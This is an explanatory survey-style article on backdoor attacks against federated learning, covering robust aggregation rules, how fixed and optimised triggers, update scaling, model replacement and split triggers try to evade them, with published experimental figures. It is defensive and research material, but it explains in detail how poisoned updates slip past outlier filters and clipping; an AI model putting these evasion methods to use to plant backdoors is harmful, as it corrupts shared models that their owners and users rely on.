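# Backdoor attacks that optimise their trigger to pass robust aggregation in federated learning: how they work and where they stop working

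## How federated training works and how a robust server filters updates

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with their owners. Many clients (phones, hospitals, companies) each train a copy of the model on their own data, and a central server merges the results into one shared model. Next-word suggestion on phone keyboards is a standard example. Keeping the data with the clients protects privacy, but it also means that nobody checks what a client trains on. An attacker who controls a few clients can use them to plant a backdoor in the shared model. A backdoored model gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, and behaves normally otherwise.

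A server can defend itself with robust aggregation, which limits or discards client updates that lie far from the rest instead of averaging them all. This works against attacks that move the model a long way. Recent attacks compute the trigger from the current model instead of fixing it in advance, so the poisoned updates move the model less and look much like honest ones. When and why these attacks succeed depends on what the server receives and what each aggregation rule measures.

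### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave the method its name and its standard algorithm, federated averaging or FedAvg. Training runs in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server picks $n$ clients at random and sends them the global model, a long list of numbers (the weights) written $w_t$. Client $k$ starts from $w_t$ and trains by stochastic gradient descent: it takes a small batch of its own examples, works out in which direction each weight should move to reduce the model's error on that batch, takes a short step that way, and repeats, usually for several passes through its data. It ends with weights $w^k$ and sends back the difference $\Delta_k = w^k - w_t$. That difference is the client's update. The server then computes

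$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{s_k}{s_1 + \dots + s_n}\, \Delta_k ,$$

where $s_k$ is the number of examples client $k$ holds and $\eta$, the server's learning rate, sets how far the global model moves. With $\eta = 1$ the new model is just the weighted average of the clients' models.

Backdoor research usually drops the weights $s_k$. Each client reports its own dataset size, so an attacker could lie about it to gain influence. For that reason, *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark suite for federated backdoor attacks and defences, and *CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2022) give every selected client the same weight, $1/n$.

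An update has one coordinate for each of the model's weights, which makes 2.7 million for the image classifier in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018). It can be pictured as an arrow that starts at the current model and has a length (its norm) and a direction. The distance between the tips of two arrows shows how much two clients' updates differ. Classical defences have only these lengths, directions and distances, along with the individual coordinates, to work with. The server has no training examples or labels, and no record of how a client computed its update.

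Updates can leak private data. McMahan and colleagues point out that for a simple word-counting model, the non-zero entries can reveal exactly which words a user typed. Some systems therefore add secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn only the sum of the updates. As Bagdasaryan and colleagues stress, the server then cannot spot an odd update or trace it to its sender. Many defences assume that the protocol is off. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh state this assumption in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018), and Dao and colleagues grant the server a full view of every update. Other defences work around the conflict. *ByzSecAgg* (2023) combines secure aggregation with an outlier-resistant rule, using coded computing and cryptographic commitments, and Rieger and colleagues run their comparison inside protected hardware that hides the updates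 from the server's operator.

A real deployment on phones might have ten million clients or more and select only 100 to 1,000 of them per round (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019, *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*). Experiments are smaller. Bagdasaryan and colleagues selected 10 of 100 clients per round for image classification, and 100 of 83,293 Reddit users for word prediction. In both settings, a compromised client is absent from most rounds, while honest clients continue to train the model.

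### What the attacker wants and what it may change

A trigger can be a patch of pixels in the corner of an image, or a natural feature such as the green paint on a car. The optimised triggers at issue here are patterns that the attacker adds to the input. Write $\varphi(x)$ for an input $x$ with the trigger added and $\tau$ for the target label. The attacker then wants a model $f$ that makes two sums small at once, as Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, a survey, set out:

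$$\sum_{i} L\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big) \;+\; \sum_{j} L\big(f(\varphi(x_j)),\, \tau\big),$$

where $L$ is the loss, a measure of how wrong an answer is. The sum on the left keeps the model accurate on clean inputs. The sum on the right installs the backdoor.

Two figures measure the outcome of an attack. Main-task accuracy is the share of clean test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR), which some papers call backdoor accuracy, is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target label. The test set for ASR should leave out inputs that already belong to the target class. In an experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues on the image set CIFAR-10, with "bird" as the target, the baseline attack failed completely but still scored 10% because a tenth of the images were birds.

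Studies differ in how much of a client the attacker controls, and the main distinction is between data poisoning and model poisoning. In data poisoning, the attacker changes only its clients' training examples, for instance by stamping the trigger on some images and relabelling them, and the clients then train as the protocol prescribes. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the training procedure or edits the update itself. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, divide data poisoning into static and adaptive attacks. A static attacker alters the data once, before training begins. An adaptive attacker reads the current global model in each round and alters the data in response, but leaves the training procedure alone. An attack that recomputes its trigger from the latest model and then trains normally is adaptive in this sense. It needs more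 access than a one-off change to a dataset, but less than full control of the client's software.

### Three different things called stealth

Papers in this field call an attack stealthy on at least three different grounds.

Update stealth is how hard it is to tell a poisoned update from an honest one. Robust aggregation tests only this. Unchanged accuracy is a property of the finished model. Nguyen and colleagues use "stealthiness" to mean that the model's performance on clean inputs stays the same, so an operator's ordinary tests find nothing wrong. Rieger and colleagues group update stealth and unchanged accuracy together, since a server might detect the attack by checking either one. An inconspicuous trigger is one that a person looking at the altered image does not notice. Dao and colleagues use patches of 5 × 5 pixels on CIFAR-10 images, which are 32 × 32 pixels. A person can see such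 a patch, but the server does not examine the images.

An attack can leave main-task accuracy unchanged, send normal-looking updates or use a faint trigger without doing the other two. The earliest federated backdoors left main-task accuracy unchanged but sent updates perhaps a hundred times longer than normal. A trigger too faint for people to see may also be hard for a model to learn, and learning it may then require a larger change in the weights. When a paper reports that its attack is stealthy, the reader has to check which kind of stealth it measured.

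### Why a plain average fails

In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved that if the server combines updates using any fixed weighted sum, such as an average, a single malicious client can force whatever result it likes. The client subtracts everyone else's weighted contributions from the result it wants, then scales the difference to offset its own weight in the sum. Researchers call such a client Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for a machine that may send any message, including the most damaging one possible.

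The defences that follow either replace the average or protect it. Almost all of them assume that most clients are honest. In practice, researchers test attacks that control far fewer than half of the clients. Dao and colleagues, for example, let the attacker compromise 10%.

### Rules that work coordinate by coordinate

The simplest repair is to replace the average with the coordinate-wise median. For each weight separately, the server sorts the $n$ values that the clients propose and takes the middle one. The trimmed mean is a compromise between the median and the average. For each weight, the server sorts the values, removes a fixed fraction $\beta$ at the top and the same fraction at the bottom, and averages the rest. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed both methods in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*.

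These rules filter values by rank and ignore how far out an extreme value lies, so a malicious client gains nothing by sending a million instead of ten. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) states that, for the trimmed mean to work, the server must delete at least as many values at each end as there are compromised clients. Otherwise, some of the planted extremes survive. The guarantees that Yin and colleagues proved also require every honest client to draw its data from the same distribution, which federated learning does not ensure. Yin and colleagues also observed that malicious messages with moderate values are difficult to detect and can still do significant damage.

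The robust learning rate (RLR) defence compares only the signs of the values in clients' updates. For each weight, the server counts how many updates would raise it and how many would lower it. If one side outnumbers the other by a preset margin, the server applies the average as usual. Otherwise, it reverses the step. The reasoning is that a few attackers push on weights that honest clients' updates barely change or disagree about, so weak agreement suggests a backdoor. But honest clients with very different data also disagree about many weights, and the server then reverses legitimate learning along with the attack.

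### Rules that measure distance

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, treats each update as a whole. The server first fixes $f$, the number of malicious clients it wants to tolerate. For each update $\Delta_i$ it finds the $n-f-2$ other updates closest to it and adds up the squared distances:

$$\text{score}(i) = \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{nearest } n-f-2} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2 .$$

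The update with the lowest score becomes the result of the round, and the server ignores all the others.

Krum counts only distances to near neighbours because summing the distances to all updates would let two malicious clients defeat it together. One could send an enormous update that drags the centre of the whole group far from the honest cluster, and the other could place its update exactly at that displaced centre and be selected. Under Krum, the enormous update is not a near neighbour of any other update, so it has no effect. The proof requires $n > 2f + 2$, honest updates that are independent draws from one distribution, and random variation in those updates that is small compared with the true gradient, the direction of steepest improvement. The last condition fails late in training, when the gradient shrinks and the noise does not. Blanchard and colleagues say that malicious clients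 can exploit the noise at that stage.

Krum keeps only one update out of $n$, so it discards most of the honest ones. Multi-Krum keeps $m$ updates and averages them. In the 2017 version, the server runs Krum, sets the selected update aside, and repeats until it has $m$. The version now common takes less computation because it computes the scores once and averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores. Blanchard and colleagues mentioned this shortcut but did not prove it robust. Practitioners adopted it because it did better than Krum in experiments. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof of its robustness.

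The geometric median extends the median from single numbers to whole updates. It is the point $z$ with the smallest total distance to all of them, $\sum_k \lVert z - \Delta_k \rVert$. Squaring the distances would give the ordinary average, which a single remote update can shift by any amount. Pillutla and colleagues use the geometric median in their method, RFA. They apply it to the clients' models rather than to the updates, which is equivalent because all clients in a round start from the same global model. No formula gives the geometric median directly, so the server approximates it in steps. It starts from an average, weights each client by one over its distance from the current estimate, averages again with those weights, and repeats. *FedSECA* (2024), which tests RFA among other rules, uses three repetitions. Remote updates lose weight with each repetition, but none is removed entirely.

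RFA has a practical advantage over Krum because each of its passes is a weighted average, which a secure-aggregation protocol can compute without revealing any single update. This takes about three times as much communication as plain averaging. RFA tolerates corrupted clients with up to half of the total weight. Its convergence proof assumes that clients hold similar data, and compromised clients must follow the averaging protocol correctly even if the updates they submit are malicious.

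### Rules that look at length and direction

Norm clipping compares nothing with anything. The server sets a maximum length $M$ and shrinks every longer update to fit:

$$\Delta_k \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{\Delta_k}{\max\!\big(1,\ \lVert \Delta_k \rVert / M\big)} .$$

Clipping leaves short updates unchanged and never changes an update's direction. Sun and colleagues add a step they call weak differential privacy, in which the server adds a little random noise to the weights after clipping. True differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the model reveals almost nothing about any one participant, needs much more noise. The smaller amount is meant to blur fine adjustments. Both steps are based on the premise that a backdoor requires either a long update or a precise one.

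FoolsGold, a defence by Fung and colleagues, is designed for attackers who register many fake clients (sybils). If the sybils outnumber the honest clients, defences that rely on an honest majority fail. In their demonstration, ten honest clients each held images of a single handwritten digit. Adding one sybil with 1s mislabelled as 7s made the shared model classify 35.9% of 1s as 7s. Adding a second raised this to 96.2%, because the two sybils outnumbered the only honest client with 1s. Fung and colleagues noticed that sybils with a common goal repeatedly send updates that point in similar directions, while honest clients with different data do not. The server therefore keeps a running total of each client's updates, measures the angles between these totals (cosine similarity), and lowers the learning rate of clients whose totals point in similar directions. It uses angles because an attacker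 can rescale an update freely, but changing its direction to avoid detection weakens the attack.

FoolsGold penalises clients whose updates are similar to others', whereas Krum favours them. FoolsGold does not need an estimate of the number of attackers, but it does need honest clients' updates to differ from one another. It can also miss a lone malicious client, because no other client sends a similar update.

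FLAME combines several of these ideas. According to *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the server first clusters the updates by cosine similarity to remove malicious ones, then clips the remaining updates to the median norm, and finally adds noise. An update that points in an unusual direction should fall outside the main cluster, clipping shortens one that points the right way but is too long, and the noise should mask any small, precise change that remains. Clustering assumes that honest clients form the larger group, and the clipping bound assumes that the median client is honest. The server calculates this bound from the updates themselves, so nobody has to guess $M$ in advance.

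All of these rules use only the updates, without testing how the model behaves on inputs. Other defences test that behaviour or repair the model after aggregation.

### Seven updates, worked through

Suppose the model has a single weight and seven clients send updates. Six are honest and propose changes of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1.3, 1.6 and 2.1, with a mean of 1.1. The table shows the server's result when the seventh, malicious client sends 10 and when it sends 1.2. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values, and the clipping bound is 2. Krum and Multi-Krum assume one attacker ($f = 1$), and Multi-Krum keeps six updates.

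| Rule | Malicious update 10 | Malicious update 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 2.37 | 1.11 |
| Median | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.28 | 1.10 |
| Krum | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| Multi-Krum | 1.10 | 0.95 |
| Clipping, then mean | 1.21 | 1.10 |

The malicious update of 10 more than doubles the plain mean. It is too extreme to be the median, and the trimmed mean removes it along with the honest 0.2. Krum sums each update's squared distances to its four nearest neighbours (7 − 1 − 2 = 4) and selects the update with the lowest total. The update at 10 scores about 291, while the selected update, 0.9, scores 1.30. Multi-Krum drops the 10 and recovers the honest mean exactly. Clipping alone keeps the malicious update but shrinks it to 2.

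Now take the mild one. The value 1.2 lies inside the honest range, and its four nearest neighbours are 1.3, 0.9, 1.6 and 0.5, so its score is

$$0.1^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.4^2 + 0.7^2 = 0.75 .$$

No honest update scores better than 0.90, so Krum selects the malicious update and discards all six honest ones. The median also selects the malicious update. The trimmed mean keeps it and removes two honest updates, 0.2 and 2.1. Multi-Krum, which may discard one update, discards 2.1. Each rule worked as designed and removed what lay farthest out, which in this case came from honest clients with unusual data.

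With one weight, a change of 1.2 does no harm because the honest clients sent similar changes. Real updates have millions of coordinates, so a malicious client can stay within the normal range of distances while using a small, consistent part of its update for the backdoor. Formal bounds on robust aggregation address how much damage an update within that range can do.

### Why honest updates spread out

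The malicious value of 1.6 does not stand out in the example because the honest values are widely spread. It is closer to the honest mean than three of the six honest updates are. If the six honest clients had proposed values between 1.0 and 1.2, 1.6 would have been an obvious outlier.

In real systems, clients' updates differ mainly because their data differ, and each client trains to reduce the error on its own examples. If all clients held random samples from the same pool, their error functions would be similar and their updates would agree apart from noise. McMahan and colleagues define the non-IID setting ("not independent and identically distributed") as the case where this fails, and one client's error can be an arbitrarily bad approximation of the error over all clients' data. For example, a phone full of dog photos and a phone full of receipts push the weights in different directions.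 Several passes of local training widen the difference, because each client moves further towards its own optimum before the server averages again.

Experimenters simulate uneven client data in several ways. Rieger and colleagues describe a mild form, in which every client has every label in unequal amounts, and a severe form, in which each client has only one label. A common method draws each client's mix of labels from a Dirichlet distribution, where smaller values of the parameter $\alpha$ make the mixes more uneven. Dao and colleagues found that papers used values from 0.2 to 0.9, and this variation alone makes reported results hard to compare. Other datasets divide naturally, such as FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters in which each writer is one client.

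A defence that sets its limits from honest clients' updates becomes more permissive as those clients become more diverse. *FTA* (2023) reports that honest updates in round 10 had a norm of about 1.2 on FEMNIST and only 0.3 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The server in that test derived its clipping bound from the average norm of the updates, leaving out the largest and smallest. On FEMNIST the bound was so loose that it barely affected the malicious updates. The two datasets differ in more than heterogeneity, so heterogeneity doesn't account for all of the fourfold gap.

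A stricter filter can also make the model less accurate. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained a word-prediction model with median aggregation and no attacker present. It reached 16.2% accuracy, compared with 19.3% with averaging, because the median discarded what the model could have learned from unusual users. They argue that a federated server should accept models that diverge from the rest, since the purpose of including such clients is to learn from them.

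### Early history: scaled updates and the dispute over clipping

The first federated backdoors, from 2018, were crude. Bagdasaryan and colleagues first had a client train on poisoned data and submit the result, but averaging diluted the backdoor and later rounds erased it. They then multiplied the poisoned update, by a factor of 100 in their experiments, so that it survived averaging and the attacker's model roughly replaced the global model. This method, called model replacement, needed only one client in one round. The backdoor immediately worked on nearly 100% of test inputs and then faded over the following rounds, with no loss on the main task. In image classification, an attacker controlling 1% of the clients did as well as a data-poisoning attacker controlling 20%.

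A server can easily detect an update a hundred times too long, so the same paper describes a variant called constrain-and-scale, in which the attacker adds a penalty to its training objective for whatever the server's detector would flag as abnormal. The paper also shows how an attacker can exploit Krum. Honest updates in a round scatter widely, so a malicious model placed close to the current global model lies in the densest region, and Krum selects it. It then becomes the next global model without being averaged with other updates. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes later attacks that kept the norm and variance of their updates within normal limits or split one trigger among several clients.

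Sun and colleagues replied in 2019 that modest defences might be enough. They trained on handwritten digits from 3,383 writers, with 30 clients per round. The attacker knew the clipping bound and tried to make the model read certain writers' sevens as ones. With one malicious client in every round, a bound of 3 stopped the attack and barely affected performance on the main task. In most rounds, nine out of ten honest updates had norms below 2, so clipping left them unchanged. A bound of 5 did not stop the attack by itself, but it helped when the server also added a little noise. With fewer than 1% of clients compromised, the attack performed poorly even without a defence.

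Bagdasaryan and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about clipping with noise. In their word-prediction task, the backdoor remained effective when the attacker held 5% of the clients in a round, and settings strict enough to defeat it also ruined the model's ordinary accuracy. The two results are compatible because the defence needs a clipping bound that is large enough for honest clients' updates but too small for the attack. Such a bound existed for the digit task, but there was no usable one for word prediction.

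Later measurements support this. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) found that a clipping bound of 10 left backdoor accuracy between 60% and 70% on a Reddit text task, and that adding noise lowered it by only about five more points. On Sentiment140, a set of short messages labelled by mood, clipping lowered it to 43%, and clipping with noise to 35%. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) attacked the numerical representations of rare words, which honest clients seldom change. At the tightest clipping bound that preserved clean performance, the backdoor ended almost as strong as with no defence, because the attack changed so little of the model that clipping had little to remove. With enough noise to noticeably hurt performance on the main task, the backdoor still worked about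 75% of the time.

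## Why a fixed trigger forces a choice between strength and stealth

Clipping and outlier filters stop a backdoor only when installing it requires an update that differs noticeably from honest ones. If the attacker fixes the trigger in advance, a short calculation gives the size of that difference. It also shows why most ways of strengthening the backdoor make the update easier to detect.

### What the trigger adds to an update

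Suppose a malicious client poisons a share $\alpha$ of its training examples with the trigger and then trains normally. Each training step follows the gradient of the loss. The loss is an average over the examples, so its gradient splits in the same proportions:

$$g_{\text{mal}} = (1-\alpha)\, g_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, g_{\text{trig}} .$$

*Concealing Backdoor Model Updates in Federated Learning by Trigger-Optimized Data Poisoning* (Zhang, Gong and Reiter, 2024) builds its analysis on this sum. An honest client with the same clean data would have the gradient $g_{\text{clean}}$, so poisoning shifts the gradient by $\alpha\,(g_{\text{trig}} - g_{\text{clean}})$. With a fixed trigger, the attacker can shrink this shift only by lowering $\alpha$.

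The linear model that Zhang and colleagues use shows why $g_{\text{trig}}$ differs so much from $g_{\text{clean}}$. For one triggered example the gradient is

$$2\,\varphi(x)^{\top}\big(\varphi(x)\beta - y_\tau\big),$$

where $\beta$ holds the weights and $y_\tau$ is the output that stands for the target label. The bracket is the model's error. A model that has never met the trigger still classifies a triggered photo of a dog as a dog, so the error is large on almost every poisoned example. On clean examples, a well-trained model makes mostly small errors. The factor in front of the bracket contains the pixel values. The trigger sets the same pixels to the same values in every poisoned image, so their contributions to the gradient add up. In clean images the values at those positions vary, and their contributions partly cancel. The poisoned examples therefore push consistently on weights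 that honest clients barely move. The push weakens once the global model has learned the backdoor, but it returns when rounds of honest training erase what the model learned.

The effect on the update's direction is easy to estimate. Assume that $g_{\text{trig}}$ is perpendicular to $g_{\text{clean}}$ and $r$ times as long. The cosine similarity between the malicious and the honest gradient is then

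$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\, r\right)^2}} .$$

For example, when $r = 5$, a client that poisons 20 of the 64 examples in each batch gets a similarity of 0.40, an angle of 66 degrees. If it poisons only 5 of the 64, the similarity is 0.92 and the angle is 23 degrees. The formula is exact only for a single step, whereas a client's update adds up many steps. The server also has no copy of $g_{\text{clean}}$, so it can only compare the update with the other clients' updates, which are scattered.

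What enters the global model is an average. If $m$ of the $n$ clients in a round are malicious and each multiplies its update by a factor $s$, the backdoor part of a plain average is

$$\frac{m}{n}\; s\,\alpha\; g_{\text{trig}} ,$$

while the backdoor part of each malicious update is $s\,\alpha\,g_{\text{trig}}$. Raising $\alpha$ or $s$ strengthens the backdoor and makes each malicious update more unusual by the same factor. Raising $m$ strengthens the backdoor without changing the individual updates, but the attacker has to compromise more clients.

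### Poisoning more data or using a larger trigger

Zhang and colleagues note that a lower poison rate produces stealthier updates. It also weakens the attack's effect on the model in each round, so honest clients can more easily outweigh it. Experimenters choose quite different rates to balance stealth and strength. Dao and colleagues poison 20 of 64 examples per batch, and Zhang and colleagues poison half of all local data.

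Enlarging the trigger also makes it easier to learn. Zhang and colleagues tested fixed triggers of 9 to 100 pixels on CIFAR-10, with 2 of 50 clients malicious. Under median aggregation, the ASR at the end of training rose from 23% with 9 pixels to 99% with 100. Under FLAME, which clusters and clips updates, the ASR was 18% with 9 pixels, 12% with 49 and 33% with 100. They suggest that larger fixed triggers push the malicious updates further from the honest ones, so a stricter filter catches more of them. A 100-pixel trigger also covers about a tenth of the image, so a person can easily see it.

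### Scaling the update

The scaling factor for model replacement follows from the averaging formula. Once the global model has converged, honest updates nearly cancel, which leaves $w_{t+1} \approx w_t + \frac{\eta}{n}\Delta$. Setting this equal to the attacker's own model $X$ gives

$$\Delta = \frac{n}{\eta}\,(X - w_t).$$

*SADBA* (Feng, Lai and colleagues, 2025) gives this factor and divides it among the attackers when several take part in the same round. With ten clients per round and a server learning rate of 0.1, the factor is 100. Convergence helps the attacker because honest updates no longer compete with its own. It also makes the attack easier to detect, because $g_{\text{clean}}$ is small and the trigger's contribution dominates the malicious update.

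Zhang and colleagues measured how scaling malicious updates affects backdoor attacks against FLAME. They used FEMNIST with 100 clients, of which 5% were malicious, and multiplied the malicious updates by 0.5, 1, 3, 9, 33 or 129. Without scaling (a factor of 1), the ASR was high for a fixed trigger, a fixed trigger split among the attackers, and DPOT, the optimised-trigger attack that Zhang and colleagues proposed. Larger factors greatly reduced the ASR of all three, though DPOT's fell less. A factor of 0.5 also gave a lower ASR than 1, because halving an update halves its contribution to the average.

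FLAME's clipping step alone would only cut a scaled update back to ordinary length, so the attack would work about as well as it did without scaling. The larger drop suggests that the clustering step also rejected the scaled updates. Scaling keeps an update's direction but changes the angle between the resulting local models, so a filter that compares whole models can detect it.

An unscaled fixed trigger does not always get past FLAME. On CIFAR-10, the fixed trigger in the same paper reached an ASR of only 19% against FLAME. The attack could be strong enough to work on FEMNIST without becoming too conspicuous, but this was not possible on CIFAR-10 with that trigger size and number of attackers.

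### One scaled round or many ordinary ones

An attacker can avoid scaling by sending ordinary-length updates over many rounds and letting the backdoor build up. Dao and colleagues compared both strategies in their benchmark BackFed, using the same fixed trigger. In the scaled attack, each malicious client took part in a single round and tried to replace the global model. The unscaled attack lasted 300 rounds. The server sampled 10 of 100 clients at random each round, and 10 of the 100 were malicious, so a round included one malicious client on average. The table gives the ASR on CIFAR-10, in per cent, averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack.

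| Aggregation rule | Scaled, one round | Unscaled, many rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.4 | 58.2 |
| Median | 49.8 | 59.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.8 | 82.6 |
| Geometric median (RFA) | 23.3 | 81.0 |
| Krum | 75.8 | 5.1 |
| Norm clipping | 0.0 | 48.9 |
| FoolsGold | 100.0 | 86.5 |
| Robust learning rate | 0.0 | 11.3 |

The trimmed mean nearly eliminated the scaled attack, because a large scaling factor pushes most of an update's coordinates into the range that the server trims, and the attacker had no later round to try again. Most coordinates of an unscaled update have unremarkable values, so much of the update survives trimming and the backdoor accumulates over hundreds of rounds. Dao and colleagues attribute the failure of the trimmed mean and the median to the low poison rate, which leaves only subtle differences to detect.

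The unscaled attack did better under the trimmed mean than under plain averaging, but the backdoor faded faster. After the attack ended, the ASR stayed above 50% for 20 rounds under the trimmed mean and for 263 under averaging. Dao and colleagues found that raising the server's learning rate also made the attack stronger and the backdoor fade faster. The gap between the two rules may therefore partly reflect how far the server moves the model in each round.

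Krum stopped the unscaled attack because it measures distance across all coordinates at once. The image classifier has about 11 million weights, and a shift too small to stand out in any one of them can still add up to a measurable distance. Krum therefore almost never selects a poisoned update that is slightly further out than the honest ones, and an update it doesn't select contributes nothing to the model. A related test by Dao and colleagues supports this explanation. They gave a Multi-Krum server the number of malicious updates in each round and had it discard that many. It correctly identified 83% of the poisoned updates from the fixed-trigger attack, and the ASR fell to 12.2%.

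FLAME did far worse in the same test. It caught 11.5% of the malicious updates, and only 4.1% of the updates it rejected were malicious. Attackers made up at least a tenth of the clients in these rounds, so FLAME rejected a larger share of the honest clients than of the malicious ones.

The scaled attack's 75.8% under Krum is harder to explain. Dao and colleagues reason that scaled updates are far from the honest ones but close to each other, so Krum tends to select them. This can only work if several attackers take part in the same round, since a lone scaled update has no near neighbours. Scaling also multiplies the distances between malicious updates, so they must be very similar before scaling. On FEMNIST, the scaled attack reached only 0.6% under Krum, so Krum does not always fail against it as it did on CIFAR-10.

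There is some further evidence that Krum works against unscaled fixed triggers. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) reports a backdoor ASR of 94.9% with averaging, 49.8% with the trimmed mean or median, and 6.4% with Krum. The paper attributes Krum's result to the trigger, which changed the malicious update enough for Krum to reject it consistently. The experiment had only four clients, too few for Krum's proof to apply even with a single attacker. With four clients, the trimmed mean and the median also give identical results.

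Zhang and colleagues obtained the opposite result in their CIFAR-10 tests, where the fixed trigger reached 100% under Krum with 2 of 50 clients malicious. Their attack began in the first round of training, whereas Dao and colleagues attacked a converged model. The decomposition suggests that starting early helps the attack because an untrained model makes large errors on clean examples too, so $g_{\text{clean}}$ is long and the trigger's contribution stands out less. Krum also trained a poor model in their tests, with 47.2% accuracy without any attack, compared with 70.3% for averaging. Zhang and colleagues caution against generalising from defences with such low accuracy.

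The robust learning rate did well against both strategies in the table, but it also made the model much less accurate. On FEMNIST without an attacker, the model reached 27.9% accuracy, compared with 74.8% with averaging.

### Compromising more clients

An attacker that only poisons its training data, without scaling or otherwise editing its updates, needs many more clients. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, Bagdasaryan and colleagues reached 50% backdoor accuracy by compromising 8 participants and scaling their updates. With data poisoning alone, they needed 400.

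Whether adding malicious clients helps the attacker depends on the defence. Zhang and colleagues raised the share of malicious clients on CIFAR-10 from 5% to 30%. Under median aggregation, the fixed trigger's ASR, averaged over all training rounds, rose from 47% to 98%. Under FLAME, the ASR at the end of training stayed between 16% and 19%. Each added client shifts the median a little further, but a filter that can detect one poisoned update can usually detect several similar ones, as long as most clients are honest.

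### Splitting the trigger among clients

Splitting a trigger seems to offer a way to avoid the trade-off. *DBA* (distributed backdoor attack; Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) divides a pixel pattern into pieces and gives each malicious client one piece for poisoning its data. At test time, the attacker adds the whole pattern to an image. The idea is that each client makes a smaller, less suspicious change, and the server combines these changes into a complete backdoor. Xie and colleagues reported that this attack was stronger, longer-lasting and harder to detect than one in which a single attacker uses the whole trigger. Many later attacks adopted the idea, and DBA became a standard test for defences.

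Wang, Shen and Lam (2025), in *Unveiling Hidden Threats*, argue that each piece of a split trigger is a weaker signal than the whole, so the attacker must poison more data to compensate and thereby risks exposure. Their model of the attack sums the strength of each piece times the share of poisoned data over the malicious clients, but they assumed this relationship and did not measure it. Dao and colleagues measured a loss with equal numbers of trigger pixels, random client sampling and plain averaging. The split trigger reached 37.8% on CIFAR-10 and 0.2% on FEMNIST, compared with 58.2% and 65.2% for the whole one. They attribute the loss to timing, because the original experiments had all attackers take part in the same rounds and the split attack improved when they restored that condition.

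In *SoK*, a systematic review with new experiments, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) identify a more basic problem with the original comparison. It compared four attackers, each with a piece of the trigger, with one attacker who had the whole trigger. It matched the number of trigger pixels but let the split attack send more poisoned updates, so any advantage could come from the extra attackers. None of the 19 attack studies they reviewed compared a split trigger with a whole trigger used by the same attackers.

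They ran that comparison themselves in 875 training runs. The runs in each comparison used the same clients, data and client selection order, and differed only in the number of attackers or in how the attackers divided the trigger. In the main setting, a server using plain averaging sampled 10 of 100 clients per round for 200 rounds, and then honest clients trained alone for another 100. The malicious clients did not scale their updates. The table gives the average ASR, in per cent, for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

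| Attackers and trigger | End of attack | After 100 honest rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One, whole trigger | 51.5 | 17.2 |
| Four, whole trigger | 87.0 | 53.2 |
| Four, one piece each | 86.4 | 43.6 |
| Four, two overlapping pieces each | 88.4 | 56.6 |

The whole gain comes from using four attackers instead of one, and splitting the trigger among them then makes the backdoor fade faster. Across all datasets and networks tested, adding attackers raised the ASR in every repetition, by 7.5 to 83.4 points on average. The gains were largest with 14 attackers instead of four. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the ASR by −16.5 to +18.5 points where both versions had the same opportunity for tuning.

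That condition matters because, on two small networks, the split trigger ended the attack more than 50 points behind the whole one. Lian and colleagues had set the amount of local training to suit the whole trigger, but the pieces needed more. When they chose the best amount for each version, the split trigger did as well as the whole one or slightly better.

They also recreated the original paper's setting, in which attackers send scaled updates one after another. After 100 honest rounds, four attackers that each used a piece of the trigger kept 8.5 points more ASR than one attacker that attacked once, which reproduces the reported advantage. But the number of poisoned updates mattered far more than the number of pieces. Four attackers with the whole trigger kept 22.8 points more than the single attacker, and one attacker that attacked four times came within 6.1 points of those four.

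Splitting the trigger did help when the pieces were far apart. The original trigger consists of four short bars close together in one corner of the image. When Lian and colleagues moved one bar to each corner, the split trigger beat the whole one in every repetition on CIFAR-10 with two networks, on a greyscale version of CIFAR-10 and on a set of traffic signs. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the split trigger led by 16.6 points after 100 honest rounds, whereas it had trailed by 9.6 when the bars were close together. Moving the bars raised the split trigger's ASR by 28.5 points but barely changed the whole trigger's.

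They do not know whether the distance between the pieces or their position at the edge of the image explains this. They added these runs after seeing the main results and treat them as exploratory. Each comparison used five repetitions, and none involved an optimised trigger.

Models trained on pieces of the trigger also learned to respond to single pieces, which the design did not intend. The most effective single piece typically achieved 86% of the whole trigger's ASR, compared with 19% in models trained on the whole trigger. The attackers had planted several partly independent backdoors, so a defence tested only against the complete pattern may miss some of them.

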